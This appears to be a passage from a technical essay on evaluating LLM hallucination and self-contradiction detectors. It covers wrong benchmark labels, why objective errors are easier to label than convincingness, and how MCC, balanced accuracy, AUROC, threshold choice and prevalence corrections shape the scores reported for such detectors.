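ChatGPT generated the faulty summaries in HaluEval, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* lists the benchmark as lacking human-verified labels. Results on HaluEval are therefore poor evidence of how people judge summaries.

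The audit was also small, and the paper's own authors did the annotation, labelling only sentences that all five judges had flagged. Still, the confirmed cases show that some summaries labelled faithful contain errors. The evidence that annotators average across sentences is less certain. Annotators who follow the strict rule but sometimes overlook a bad sentence could produce a similar pattern, because they are less likely to miss every bad sentence when a summary has several.

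Labelling single sentences doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims and compared the judges' verdicts on the claims with the human label for the sentence. The mean of the verdicts fitted better in all ten comparisons. They also reviewed 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had rejected a claim, and confirmed errors in nine. One of the nine gave the wrong number for a city resolution but was otherwise correct.

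If annotators pass a summary with one bad sentence in ten, a detector that fails any summary containing a bad sentence gets a false positive. Such labels favor detectors that average their sentence scores, which may be part of why the mean score usually beats the minimum on benchmarks. Trivia+ instead labels each sentence and gives the whole answer the strictest of those labels.

### Items on which careful annotators differ

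Some labels remain uncertain even when people check every sentence. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label summaries by ten models. They sorted possible errors into three types, of which the first two cover doubtful cases:

- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether the passage supports the text.
- **Benign:** the passage clearly doesn't support the text, but common knowledge or reasoning does, and a reader would accept it.
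- **Unwanted:** the text contradicts the passage, or has no support there or elsewhere.

The detail that the pollsters worked in twelve regions could count as benign if it is true. When the annotators first worked alone, Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, it was 0.68 when they only had to separate unwanted errors from consistent or benign text, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category.

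How doubtful cases are counted changes the results considerably. If only unwanted errors count, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries and 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained at least one. Including questionable and benign cases raises the figures to 66% and 84%, and Claude drops from fourth to joint seventh among the ten models.

The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on the 660 summaries in FaithBench reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%. Scores were low partly because the researchers chose passages for which five popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries, and when detectors disagree on a yes/no question, some of them must be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84.0% for o3-mini with a different prompting method, so the items were not impossible. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but its scores don't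 predict how detectors would do on ordinary text.

### Audits of existing labels

Researchers who compare detectors often accept the labels without checking them. *Verify with Caution* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its analysis assumes the human labels in LLM-AggreFact are accurate. Several audits cast doubt on that assumption.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four models judged each item, and other models checked the reasoning when a verdict differed from the label. This left 344 items for human review. The researchers found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong on the other 68.

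In one ambiguous case, a statement mentioned the "Red Devils" but the article mentioned only "United". A football fan knows that both can mean Manchester United, but other readers may not. Missing or indirect context was the most common source of ambiguity, ahead of vague wording, specialised knowledge and rounded numbers.

Wrong and ambiguous items made up 16% of the sample, enough to change the detectors' ranking. Before the clean-up, the larger version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine, ahead of OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, it fell to fifth and o1 rose to second. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the items.

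Some of the labels they rejected had wrongly marked items as unsupported. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 after the review. GauntletScore's largest lead came from that dataset. Hobbs and Hinson list only 57 unsupported summaries among the 558 in its test set. The result on each of those 57 changes balanced accuracy by nearly a point, so a few wrong labels could account for much of a lead.

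An audit of RAGTruth found that the mistakes in its original labels were mostly missed errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare 2,675 responses with their original labels, and two of the authors reviewed the 1,546 disputed cases. They found about 1.7 times as many faulty responses as the original annotators had. In 676 responses, a quarter of the total, they marked an error where the original labels had none.

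Many of these errors are easy to miss. One source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other errors are arguably too small to matter, such as writing "John Doe" for a plaintiff whom the source calls "Joe Doe". The new labels may also favor the researchers' own detector, which scored best on them, because both the detector and the audit used a language model to judge what counts as an error.

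In audits of this kind, people review only the items that models dispute, so they miss any mistake that the models share with the original annotators. In one such audit, Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the texts in four datasets, and GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after correction. But they kept the original label wherever a group of models that included GPT-4 agreed with it, so the corrections could only improve the group's score. Seo and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding from their ranking the four models that had flagged items.

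### How wrong labels cap a score

Even a perfect detector gets an imperfect score if some labels are wrong. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 explanations contain a self-contradiction, a prevalence of 5%, and that 3% of all labels flip at random:

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|
| Really faulty | 485 | 15 |
| Really clean | 285 | 9,215 |

A perfect detector flags the 500 faulty explanations and no others. Only 485 of those are among the 770 explanations labeled faulty, so its recall appears to be 485/770, or 63%. Its precision appears to be 97%, its balanced accuracy 81% and its MCC 0.77. Almost all of the error in these scores comes from the 285 clean explanations mislabeled as faulty. There are that many because the set contains so many clean explanations.

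If *π* is the prevalence and *f* the share of labels that flip, then:

Apparent recall of a perfect detector = π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)f]

| Prevalence | 1% of labels wrong | 3% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 63% | 32% |
| 20% | 96% | 89% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The same share of wrong labels does far more harm when few explanations contain errors. If 3% of the labels in Feher and colleagues' data had flipped at random, about 77 of the 135 explanations labelled "self-contradiction" would contain no self-contradiction.

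Extra annotators would help. If three people each mislabel 3% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.3%, and a perfect detector's apparent recall rises to 95%. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult items, so the gain would be smaller.

For the same reason, real label errors may lower a detector's score less than random ones. The Trivia+ paper changed 15% of the test labels in several ways. Random flips lowered the accuracy of the judge prompted with examples from 73.8% to 65.6%. Using labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority lowered it less, to between 68.4% and 71.6%. The paper suggests that annotators disagree mostly on hard items, where the judge is often wrong too, so some of the wrong labels match its mistakes.

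If annotators mostly miss errors, a detector's measured precision drops instead of its recall. Suppose Yu and colleagues are right about RAGTruth and every error the original annotators marked was real. A perfect detector scored against the original labels would then have 100% recall but only about 60% precision, because about four in ten of its correct flags would count as false alarms.

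## Why these errors are easier to score than convincingness

Self-contradiction is an objective dimension of an explanation, meaning that a rater can judge it by comparing texts under a stated rule. Convincingness is subjective and harder to label, because it also depends on who is reading. Feher and colleagues asked the same group of workers both kinds of question about the same explanations, then trained classifiers to predict the answers. The classifiers did much better on the objective questions. There are several plausible reasons for this, but the result rests on weak labels.

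### Five questions about 2,621 explanations

The researchers first collected 14,121 statements that the BBC, Full Fact and FactCheck.org had checked, together with the fact-checkers' articles and short explanations. They used these to train three models to write explanations. The models differed in size and in how much of an article they could process, so their explanations varied in quality. The researchers used only articles of 1,000 to 2,500 characters so that people paid a fixed fee would not have to read long ones.

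The 41 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had passed a qualification test. Three of them, chosen at random, answered five questions about each explanation, which the questions call a "summary":

| Dimension | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | "How well does the summary capture the main idea of the article?" | 1 to 5 |
| Source contradiction | "Does the summary contradict the article?" | Yes or no |
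| Self-contradiction | "Does the summary contradict itself?" | Yes or no |
| Unsupported content | Is there "any new information in the summary" that "does not appear in the article"? | Yes or no |
| Convincingness | Would you use it "as part of an argument to convince an opposing party"? | Yes or no |

The classifiers were two sizes of DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Each question had its own classifier, trained on 2,100 explanations and tested on 521, and the researchers repeated this with five different splits. On the objective questions, the best classifiers reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.7, where guessing gives 0. They did best at spotting contradictions of the article.

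Both classifiers were only slightly better than guessing at predicting convincingness, and the larger one did worse than the smaller one. Their average error in predicting overall quality was not clearly smaller than that of a baseline that gave every explanation the same middling rating. The predictions did correlate mildly with the workers' ratings, so the classifiers could rank explanations somewhat better than chance.

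The classifiers learned to detect self-contradiction better than convincingness despite having fewer examples of it, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. The final labels marked 135 explanations as self-contradictory and 863 as convincing, so the training sets must have held roughly 110 and 690, respectively. The figure of 0.7 is less certain than the gap because each test split would have contained only about 27 self-contradictory explanations. The experiment was also early and used models that are small by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how well a current judge would do on any of the five questions.

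### Doubts about the labels

If objective questions are easier for people, the workers should have agreed on them more often. The agreement figures show no such pattern:

| Question | All three workers agreed | Partial agreement | Final "yes" labels | Final "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contradiction | 20% | 72% | 384 | 2,104 |
| Self-contradiction | 24% | 74% | 135 | 2,486 |
| Unsupported content | 12% | 66% | 167 | 2,454 |
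| Convincingness | 17% | 64% | 863 | 1,343 |

Unanimity was lower for unsupported content than for any other question, including convincingness. The two had nearly the same rate of partial agreement, which the paper does not define. No question reached 25% unanimity, the rate expected from three people flipping coins.

Unanimity this low is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that some workers agreed with the others only slightly more often than random answers would. If those were the weakest workers, unanimity should have been above 25%, so the first column may measure something else. Feher and colleagues said they did not calculate Krippendorff's alpha because different workers had judged different items, but alpha allows for that.

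Taken literally, the 24% for self-contradiction means that at least one worker in three reported a contradiction in 76% of the explanations. Only 5% were finally labeled self-contradictory, because the researchers cleaned the data heavily. They excluded every worker whose average agreement with the others was 0.75 or lower. This presumably removed people who clicked at random, but it could also remove a careful worker who noticed errors the others missed.

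Calling an explanation both self-contradictory and convincing isn't necessarily a mistake, although the paper treats it as a sign that some workers were careless. A reader could find the survey explanation convincing because of its 52% figure, notice that the last sentence conflicts with it, and still want to use the figure in an argument.

During cleaning, discarding a worker sometimes left two who disagreed. The researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) break these ties, but only on the three objective questions. ChatGPT therefore decided some of the "human" labels for contradiction and unsupported content, and the paper does not report how many. A classifier may well learn one model's habits more easily than the opinions of dozens of workers.

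This need not have widened the gap, because ties on convincingness seem to have been dropped instead. The final labels for that question cover 415 fewer explanations than the full set, presumably because the remaining workers were split on those. If so, the classifiers' data left out the most disputed cases, which should have made convincingness easier to classify.

The wording of the convincingness question is also a problem. One of the trained models wrote, "False. Wisconsin assembly did not vote to withdraw its electors for Biden." A worker might believe this and still not use it in an argument, because it denies the statement without giving evidence. Another might use it because it is short and clear. Somebody who dislikes political arguments might answer "no" to every explanation. The classifier had to predict all of these reactions from the same kind of text. A plainer question, such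 as "Does this explanation persuade you?", might have produced more consistent labels.

"Overall quality" is also a misleading name, since the question was about capturing the article's main idea. An explanation can do that without giving a good reason for its verdict. The five questions therefore provide some evidence that objective errors are easier to predict, but they are a poor way to find out why.

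### A rule and the evidence to apply it

One reason is that a rater can settle an objective question from what is on the page. She needs only the survey explanation and a definition of contradiction to decide whether the explanation contradicts itself, but to decide whether it convinces people, she would have to know what they already believe about the plan and how much they trust surveys.

Scorers need a precise rule as well as the evidence, as a study of software failures illustrates. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had gpt-5-mini write three explanations of why each of eight faulty programs had failed a test. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, received a short description of the true cause and marked each of the 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. Three language models, including gpt-5-mini, then judged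 the same explanations.

| Criterion | Share of human verdicts that were "pass" | Average share of people in the majority | Judges' average agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Explains clearly how it caused the failure | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 67% | 58% |

The twelve raters disagreed most about brevity. Anyone can count the words in an explanation, but nobody had defined how many were too many. The raters were not unanimous on any explanation, and the majority averaged only eight of the twelve, or about 67%, compared with the 63% expected if they had voted at random with the same overall pass rate. They also rated brevity the hardest of the four criteria to judge.

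The agreement figures do not support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the three criteria other than brevity, where they considered the judges less reliable. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with 91%, 78% and 90% of the human verdicts on those three criteria and 58% on brevity, slightly better than the three judges' average on each. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the reported shares, is at most about 0.16 for any judge on any criterion.

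This is because the test contained almost no errors to catch. The first two columns are identical for the first three criteria, which can only happen if most people passed each of the 24 explanations. The study is therefore decent evidence that people disagree about brevity, but it can't show whether a judge would recognise an explanation that gave the wrong cause for a failure.

An incomplete rule may also be why Feher and colleagues' workers agreed least on unsupported content. They had to look for "new information" but weren't told whether a paraphrase, a calculation or common knowledge counted. In the survey example, one worker could reasonably mark "about a tenth took neither side" as new, while another could accept it as a correct calculation.

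The classifiers may not have had the necessary evidence either. The paper lists their inputs as the claim, the verdict and the "text", up to 512 tokens. If "text" means the article, the longest articles may have slightly exceeded that limit. If it means the explanation, the classifiers never received the article and had to predict contradictions with it from other cues, perhaps vague wording. Both readings are possible because the paper also uses "verdict" for whole sentences of explanation.

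An exact enough rule can make the scoring of almost any quality objective, but it may measure that quality poorly. Porbeck and colleagues judged readability with a formula based on the length of words and sentences, rather than by asking people, and passed any text at or below a twelfth-grade reading level. They counted an explanation as grounded in the code if it mentioned at least two specific lines or functions. Two people applying these rules will always agree, but an explanation can cite two lines of code and be wrong about both. The rule for contradiction has the advantage of being close to what people care about.

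### One passage that settles the question

A rater needs to find only two conflicting claims to prove that an explanation contradicts itself, and can quote them so that anyone who doubts the judgment can check it. But to judge how convincing an explanation is, a reader has to weigh the whole text. A strong statistic in the first sentence may make up for a weak last sentence, and two readers may disagree about whether it does.

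This helps only once somebody has found the passage. Suppose an explanation contains a real contradiction, and each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of noticing it. They will all give the same answer only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), hardly more often than people flipping coins. A majority vote would catch the contradiction 65% of the time. But there is a 94% chance that at least one rater notices it, and that person can then show it to the others. An objective question can therefore produce poor agreement at first and very good agreement after a conversation. (This affects only faulty explanations, so it cannot account for all the disagreement in the fact-checking data.)

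The two experts in the comparison by Nahum and colleagues agreed more after they discussed their labels. Discussion does less to resolve disagreements about taste, as researchers found when they tried to build a test of research judgment.

### Readers who weigh things differently

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four researchers, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig et al. measured agreement by how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

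The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. Discussion seemed to help only when a researcher reported strong confidence. In those cases agreement rose from 59% to 68%, based on 65 comparisons after the discussion. The comparison with the two experts is not quite fair, because those two had talked to each other, while Baig and colleagues compared people from separate conversations. But if errors in the text had caused most of the disagreements, separate pairs should often have found the same error and agreed more afterwards.

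In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, another 9% because one of them did not know of relevant earlier work, and 6% because both found the text confusing. Pointing to a sentence or a paper can clear up most of these. But no passage in the proposal could settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work on new cases, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the transcripts into the categories.

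To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Roughly one preference in five was therefore still in dispute, even among these clearest cases.

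Models did worse. The best, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and nearly all the others scored within the range of guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Part of this shortfall had little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, and models tended to focus on how well it did so, although the instructions told raters not to. That is an objective mistake, even though the task is subjective. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and an implied 23% or so on the 18 pairs that shared one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

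A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had made a serious effort. The schedule supports this for the humans, who had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The commenter added that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well reduce misreadings, but it seems less likely to resolve differences over what makes research valuable.

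The same limit applies to convincingness. If 60% of readers find an explanation convincing, a classifier that always predicts the majority opinion will match a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. The label also depends partly on which three workers got the item, since it records the majority opinion among them. It would make more sense to predict the share of readers who are convinced. Feher and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, modelling the spread of opinions instead of one majority answer.

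### Practice on entailment data

Language models also have far more relevant training data for contradiction than for convincingness. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction, but no dataset as large records whether fact-checks convince their readers. Feher and colleagues link their results to this work, noting that models often match people at deciding whether two sentences contradict each other.

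The explanation is reasonable for many detectors, including the entailment classifiers that Laban and colleagues tested, which did better with more suitable training data. It fits the DeBERTa experiment less well, because the paper names general-purpose versions of DeBERTa, which were trained on ordinary text rather than entailment labels. Their only training on these questions came from the 2,100 rated explanations.

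A proper test would train one DeBERTa classifier on entailment pairs and then the ratings, train another on the ratings alone, and compare the gain on self-contradiction with the gain on convincingness. The paper doesn't include this test. The amount of practice data is also partly a result of the other reasons. Bowman and colleagues could collect so many pairs because most people understand what a definitely false caption is. Researchers could collect as many convincingness ratings, but those ratings would include readers' disagreements.

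### Measuring effects instead of opinions

Researchers can sometimes avoid the disagreement by measuring what happens when someone uses the text. Porbeck and colleagues gave the explanations of software failures to a model that had to repair the program. In one set of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs passed the previously failed test when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% when it scored in the bottom quarter and 50% when the model had no explanation. The causal criteria predicted successful repairs better than readability and brevity did.

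We can judge objectively whether the program passes, even if we can't judge the quality of the explanation that way. The link between explanation quality and passing is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the study used only 12 faults. An easy fault is easier to explain and to repair, so the faults themselves may account for some of the difference.

Research taste can be scored in the same way, without people having to agree on whose taste is better. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model plans a series of experiments and a separate coding agent carries them out. The model's score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the poor results on *TASTE*, because planning experiments on a fixed problem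 is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5.

The equivalent for convincingness would be recording readers' opinions of a statement before and after they read the explanation. Feher and colleagues make no claim about such changes, and warn that people who find an explanation convincing in a survey may not act differently. Even a good measure of persuasion would need careful use, since an explanation can persuade people of a false verdict.

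### Objective errors that detectors still miss

The advantages of a clear rule mostly concern the labels, and good labels do not guarantee a good detector. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built a benchmark, ReaLMistake, specifically from objective errors. By this they mean errors that people can identify with a yes or no and with high agreement. They excluded tasks such as judging whether a summary includes the important points of an article, which they consider subjective. (The "overall quality" question in the fact-checking study is close to this.)

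The benchmark contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks. In one task, the model had to explain whether passages of evidence supported each part of a statement, so these responses closely resemble fact-checking explanations. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, and a second person verified each label. They removed only 3.8% of the items because of doubtful or unrelated errors.

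When Kamoi and colleagues had experts label a sample of 210 responses, the average F1 was 95.7%. That is much higher than the crowd workers' agreement on similar questions, which suggests that the crowd workers disagreed largely because of loose instructions and hurried reading. The experts' score is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers chose the tasks for their clarity.

The language models of the time did far worse. The table shows how well some of them detected errors in GPT-4's explanations of whether the evidence supported a statement:

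| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 95% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 83% |
| Human experts (35 responses) | 95.5% | 95.5% |

When either version of GPT-4 reported an error, it was nearly always right, but it missed about nine in ten faulty explanations. Llama 2 had high recall, but its precision was only what flagging explanations at random would have given, since about 63% of them contained an error.

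The detectors may have performed poorly partly because they had to look for any error, which is a broader task than checking for one defined kind. Across the 12 models that Kamoi and colleagues tested, asking for errors in the response produced recall about 17 points higher than asking whether the response was valid, even though both prompts used the same definition of an error. Small wording changes like this had little effect on the strongest models, however. Sampling several verdicts, taking a majority vote among models and adding written steps for the evaluation did not improve results.

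These detectors are long out of date. Current ones find many more errors but still miss many self-contradictions. In the comparison by Haozheng Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol missed nearly a third of the contradictory ContraDoc documents, even with a definition in its prompt. Few readers would dispute a contradiction once someone points out the two conflicting sentences, but a detector has to find them without that help. A clear definition makes its answer easier to verify but doesn't make the sentences easier to find.

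## What a reported accuracy does and does not tell you

A detector's score depends not only on the detector but also on its threshold and on the proportion and number of faulty items in the test. Two detectors with the same score can therefore behave very differently in use.

### When errors are rare

A typical test split of the fact-checking data from Feher and colleagues contains 521 explanations, of which about 27 contradict themselves. The table compares four hypothetical detectors on such a split.

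| Detector | Contradictions caught | Contradictions missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 27 | 0 | 94.8% | Undefined | 0 |
| Cautious | 13 | 14 | 0 | 97.3% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Even-handed | 19 | 8 | 8 | 96.9% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Eager | 26 | 1 | 24 | 95.2% | 52% | 0.69 |

By accuracy, the eager detector, which catches all but one of the contradictions, is less than half a point ahead of the one that always answers "no". (For the latter, the MCC formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.)

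An MCC of about 0.7, the level Feher and colleagues reported for their best classifiers, does not mean that 70% of anything is correct. A reader who knows only the MCC can't tell which of the three detectors a real classifier resembles. The even-handed detector is right about 96.9% of the explanations and catches 70% of the contradictions. It is close to a coincidence that the second figure matches its MCC. The detector flags exactly 27 explanations, the number that are really faulty, and in that case MCC equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.704 − 0.016. The cautious detector has nearly the same MCC but misses over half of the contradictions, and almost half of the eager detector's flags are wrong.

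There is also the problem of chance. A test of 521 explanations sounds fairly large, but recall depends only on the 27 that are faulty. The usual 95% margin of error for a recall of *r* measured on *m* faulty items is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[r(1 − r) / m]

For the even-handed detector, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.704 × 0.296 / 27) = 0.17, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.88. Wilson's formula, which works better on small samples, gives 0.52 to 0.84. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 320 self-contradictory explanations, and finding that many at the same prevalence would require labeling about 6,200 explanations.

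MCC has a margin of error too. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) derives one from the four counts, and for the even-handed detector this kind of calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.83. The formula assumes a large sample, so with 27 faulty explanations the interval is only a rough guide. Feher and colleagues averaged over five splits, which makes the result somewhat more stable, but all five used the same 135 self-contradictory explanations, so they were not independent tests.

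Comparing two detectors on the same items calls for a different calculation, based on the items where their results differ. Suppose a second detector catches the same 19 contradictions as the even-handed detector plus three more, with the same false alarms. Its recall is 0.81 instead of 0.70, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the detectors differ on only three contradictions. If they were equally good, all three differences would favour the same detector a quarter of the time.

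### Equal scores, different errors

Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also have very different rates of missed faults and false alarms. In the comparison by Haozheng Liu and colleagues, Decider and gpt-6-sol tied at 82.7% on RAGTruth. Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty texts and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%.

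The table applies these error rates to 1,000 explanations. About 35% of the texts in the RAGTruth test contained an error, and 5% is close to the share of self-contradictions in the fact-checking data.

| Judge | Prevalence | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 35% | 240 | 110 | 21 | 92% | 0.71 |
| gpt-6-sol | 35% | 329 | 21 | 187 | 64% | 0.62 |
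| Decider | 5% | 34 | 16 | 30 | 53% | 0.58 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5% | 47 | 3 | 274 | 15% | 0.30 |

At 5% prevalence, a reviewer who follows up gpt-6-sol's flags has to read 321 explanations to find 47 errors. With Decider, the reviewer reads 65 explanations to find 34 errors. Only the number of clean explanations changed between the upper and lower halves of the table, and each judge's error rates stayed the same.

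Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, replacing Decider with gpt-6-sol catches about 13 more errors and adds about 243 false alarms, or about 19 for every extra error caught. That could be a good trade for a drug-safety notice but a bad one for a newspaper's comment section. At 35% prevalence, the replacement adds about two false alarms for every extra error caught.

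Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, nonetheless recommend balanced accuracy as the main score for choosing a judge. Their argument concerns a different job, comparing how often two models make errors. If one model's error rate is 10 points higher than another's, its flag rate will be higher by 10 points times the difference between the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate. That difference is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. J is 0.653 for both Decider and gpt-6-sol, so with either judge, a 10-point difference in error rates produces an average difference of 6.5 points in flag rates.

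In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but B has the higher plain accuracy and F1. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which is probably right for comparing models. Somebody who has to investigate every flag might reasonably prefer B, since A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms.

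A simulation of 100,000 cases supports using balanced accuracy to choose a judge for comparing models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the simulated judges had recall and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were worse than guessing. The advantage may well differ among judges that people would consider using.

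### Choosing a threshold

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales, and Li and colleagues use it as the main metric for the 16 methods in *OpenHalDet*. But a user has to pick one threshold, and the results at that threshold can be much worse than a high AUROC suggests.

Take an invented detector with an AUROC of 0.90, and suppose that its scores for clean and faulty explanations follow two bell curves of equal width. At a prevalence of 5%, moving the threshold has the following effects:

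| Share of errors caught | Clean explanations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% | 20% |
| 95% | 43% | 10% |

All three rows describe the same detector, which has an AUROC of 0.90. There is no threshold at which it both catches most of the errors and is usually right when it flags something, which few readers would guess from the AUROC alone.

A detector can also have a higher AUROC than another but a lower F1 at the threshold people use. In *Grounding Probes*, the best probe on the activations of a separate reader model had an AUROC of 0.894 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported passages. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the probe had an F1 of 0.763 and LettuceDetect had 0.792.

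The probe's F1 also fell to about 0.40 on texts from two models that made errors in only about 10% of their responses. Part of this fall comes from the lower share of responses with errors. If the probe's precision and recall were equal on the full test, where 35% of responses contained an error, a drop to 10% would lower F1 to about 0.52 even if the probe's error rates stayed the same. The rest of the fall suggests that these texts were also harder for the probe to classify.

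The default of 0.5 has no special status. If a detector returns well-calibrated probabilities, a user who wants the lowest total cost should flag an explanation when the probability of an error exceeds:

Threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

The threshold is 0.5 only if a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Collot and colleagues instead recommend the threshold that maximises J, which suits their purpose of comparing models but does not account for prevalence or the relative harm of the two mistakes.

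### Settings chosen on the test items

Choosing a threshold or any other setting on the test items inflates the score, as it did for the confidence cascades, and the effect is larger when few items are faulty. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a detector, all with a true recall of 0.70, on 27 self-contradictory explanations. If the settings make their mistakes independently, the best one will catch about 23 of the 27 on average, so the researcher will report a recall of about 0.85. In practice, similar settings tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation. Lowering a threshold can also raise the true recall, while causing more false alarms, but the gain in this example comes entirely from chance.

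*Grounding Probes* is unusually open about using its test split to choose settings. Its best result, an AUROC of 0.924, comes from averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's, using the weight that did best of 21 tried on the test split. By publication, about 944 configurations had been scored on that split. To estimate how much this selection inflated the results, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski repeatedly divided the test items in half, picked the best of 84 combinations on one half and scored it on the other. The selected results were too high by only 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1. Chance could inflate the results much more on a test set with only 27 faulty items than on this one, which has 2,700 items, more than 900 of them faulty.

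The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate labelled items and then keep it fixed. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) selects one threshold per method on 100 validation samples and freezes it before the main evaluation on 800 others. A sample of 100 would be too small if errors were rare, since at 5% prevalence it would contain only about five errors.

### From flag rate to error rate

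Sometimes people only need to know how many explanations are faulty, not which ones. For example, a company might run a judge over 10,000 explanations to estimate how often its chatbot contradicts itself. The share that the judge flags is usually a poor estimate, but a short calculation can correct it if the judge's error rates are known.

Let π be the true share of faulty explanations, *r* the judge's recall and *a* its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the faulty explanations and a share *a* of the clean ones, so the overall flag rate *p* is:

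p = πr + (1 − π)a = a + π(r − a)

Solving for π gives:

π = (p − a) / (r − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J again.

For gpt-6-sol, *r* is 0.941 and *a* is 0.288. If 5% of the explanations are faulty, it flags 0.05 × 0.941 + 0.95 × 0.288 = 0.321 of all explanations. Reporting 32% as the error rate would give a figure more than six times too high. The correction recovers the true rate, (0.321 − 0.288) / 0.653 = 0.05.

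Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw flag rate is too high when the true error rate is below *a* / (*a* + 1 − *r*) and too low when it is above that, where *a* is the share of sound explanations that are flagged and *r* is the share of faulty ones that are flagged. This threshold is 83% for gpt-6-sol, so its flag rate will nearly always be too high. For Decider the threshold is 9%. It would flag 6.5% of explanations if 5% were faulty, but only 26% if 35% were.

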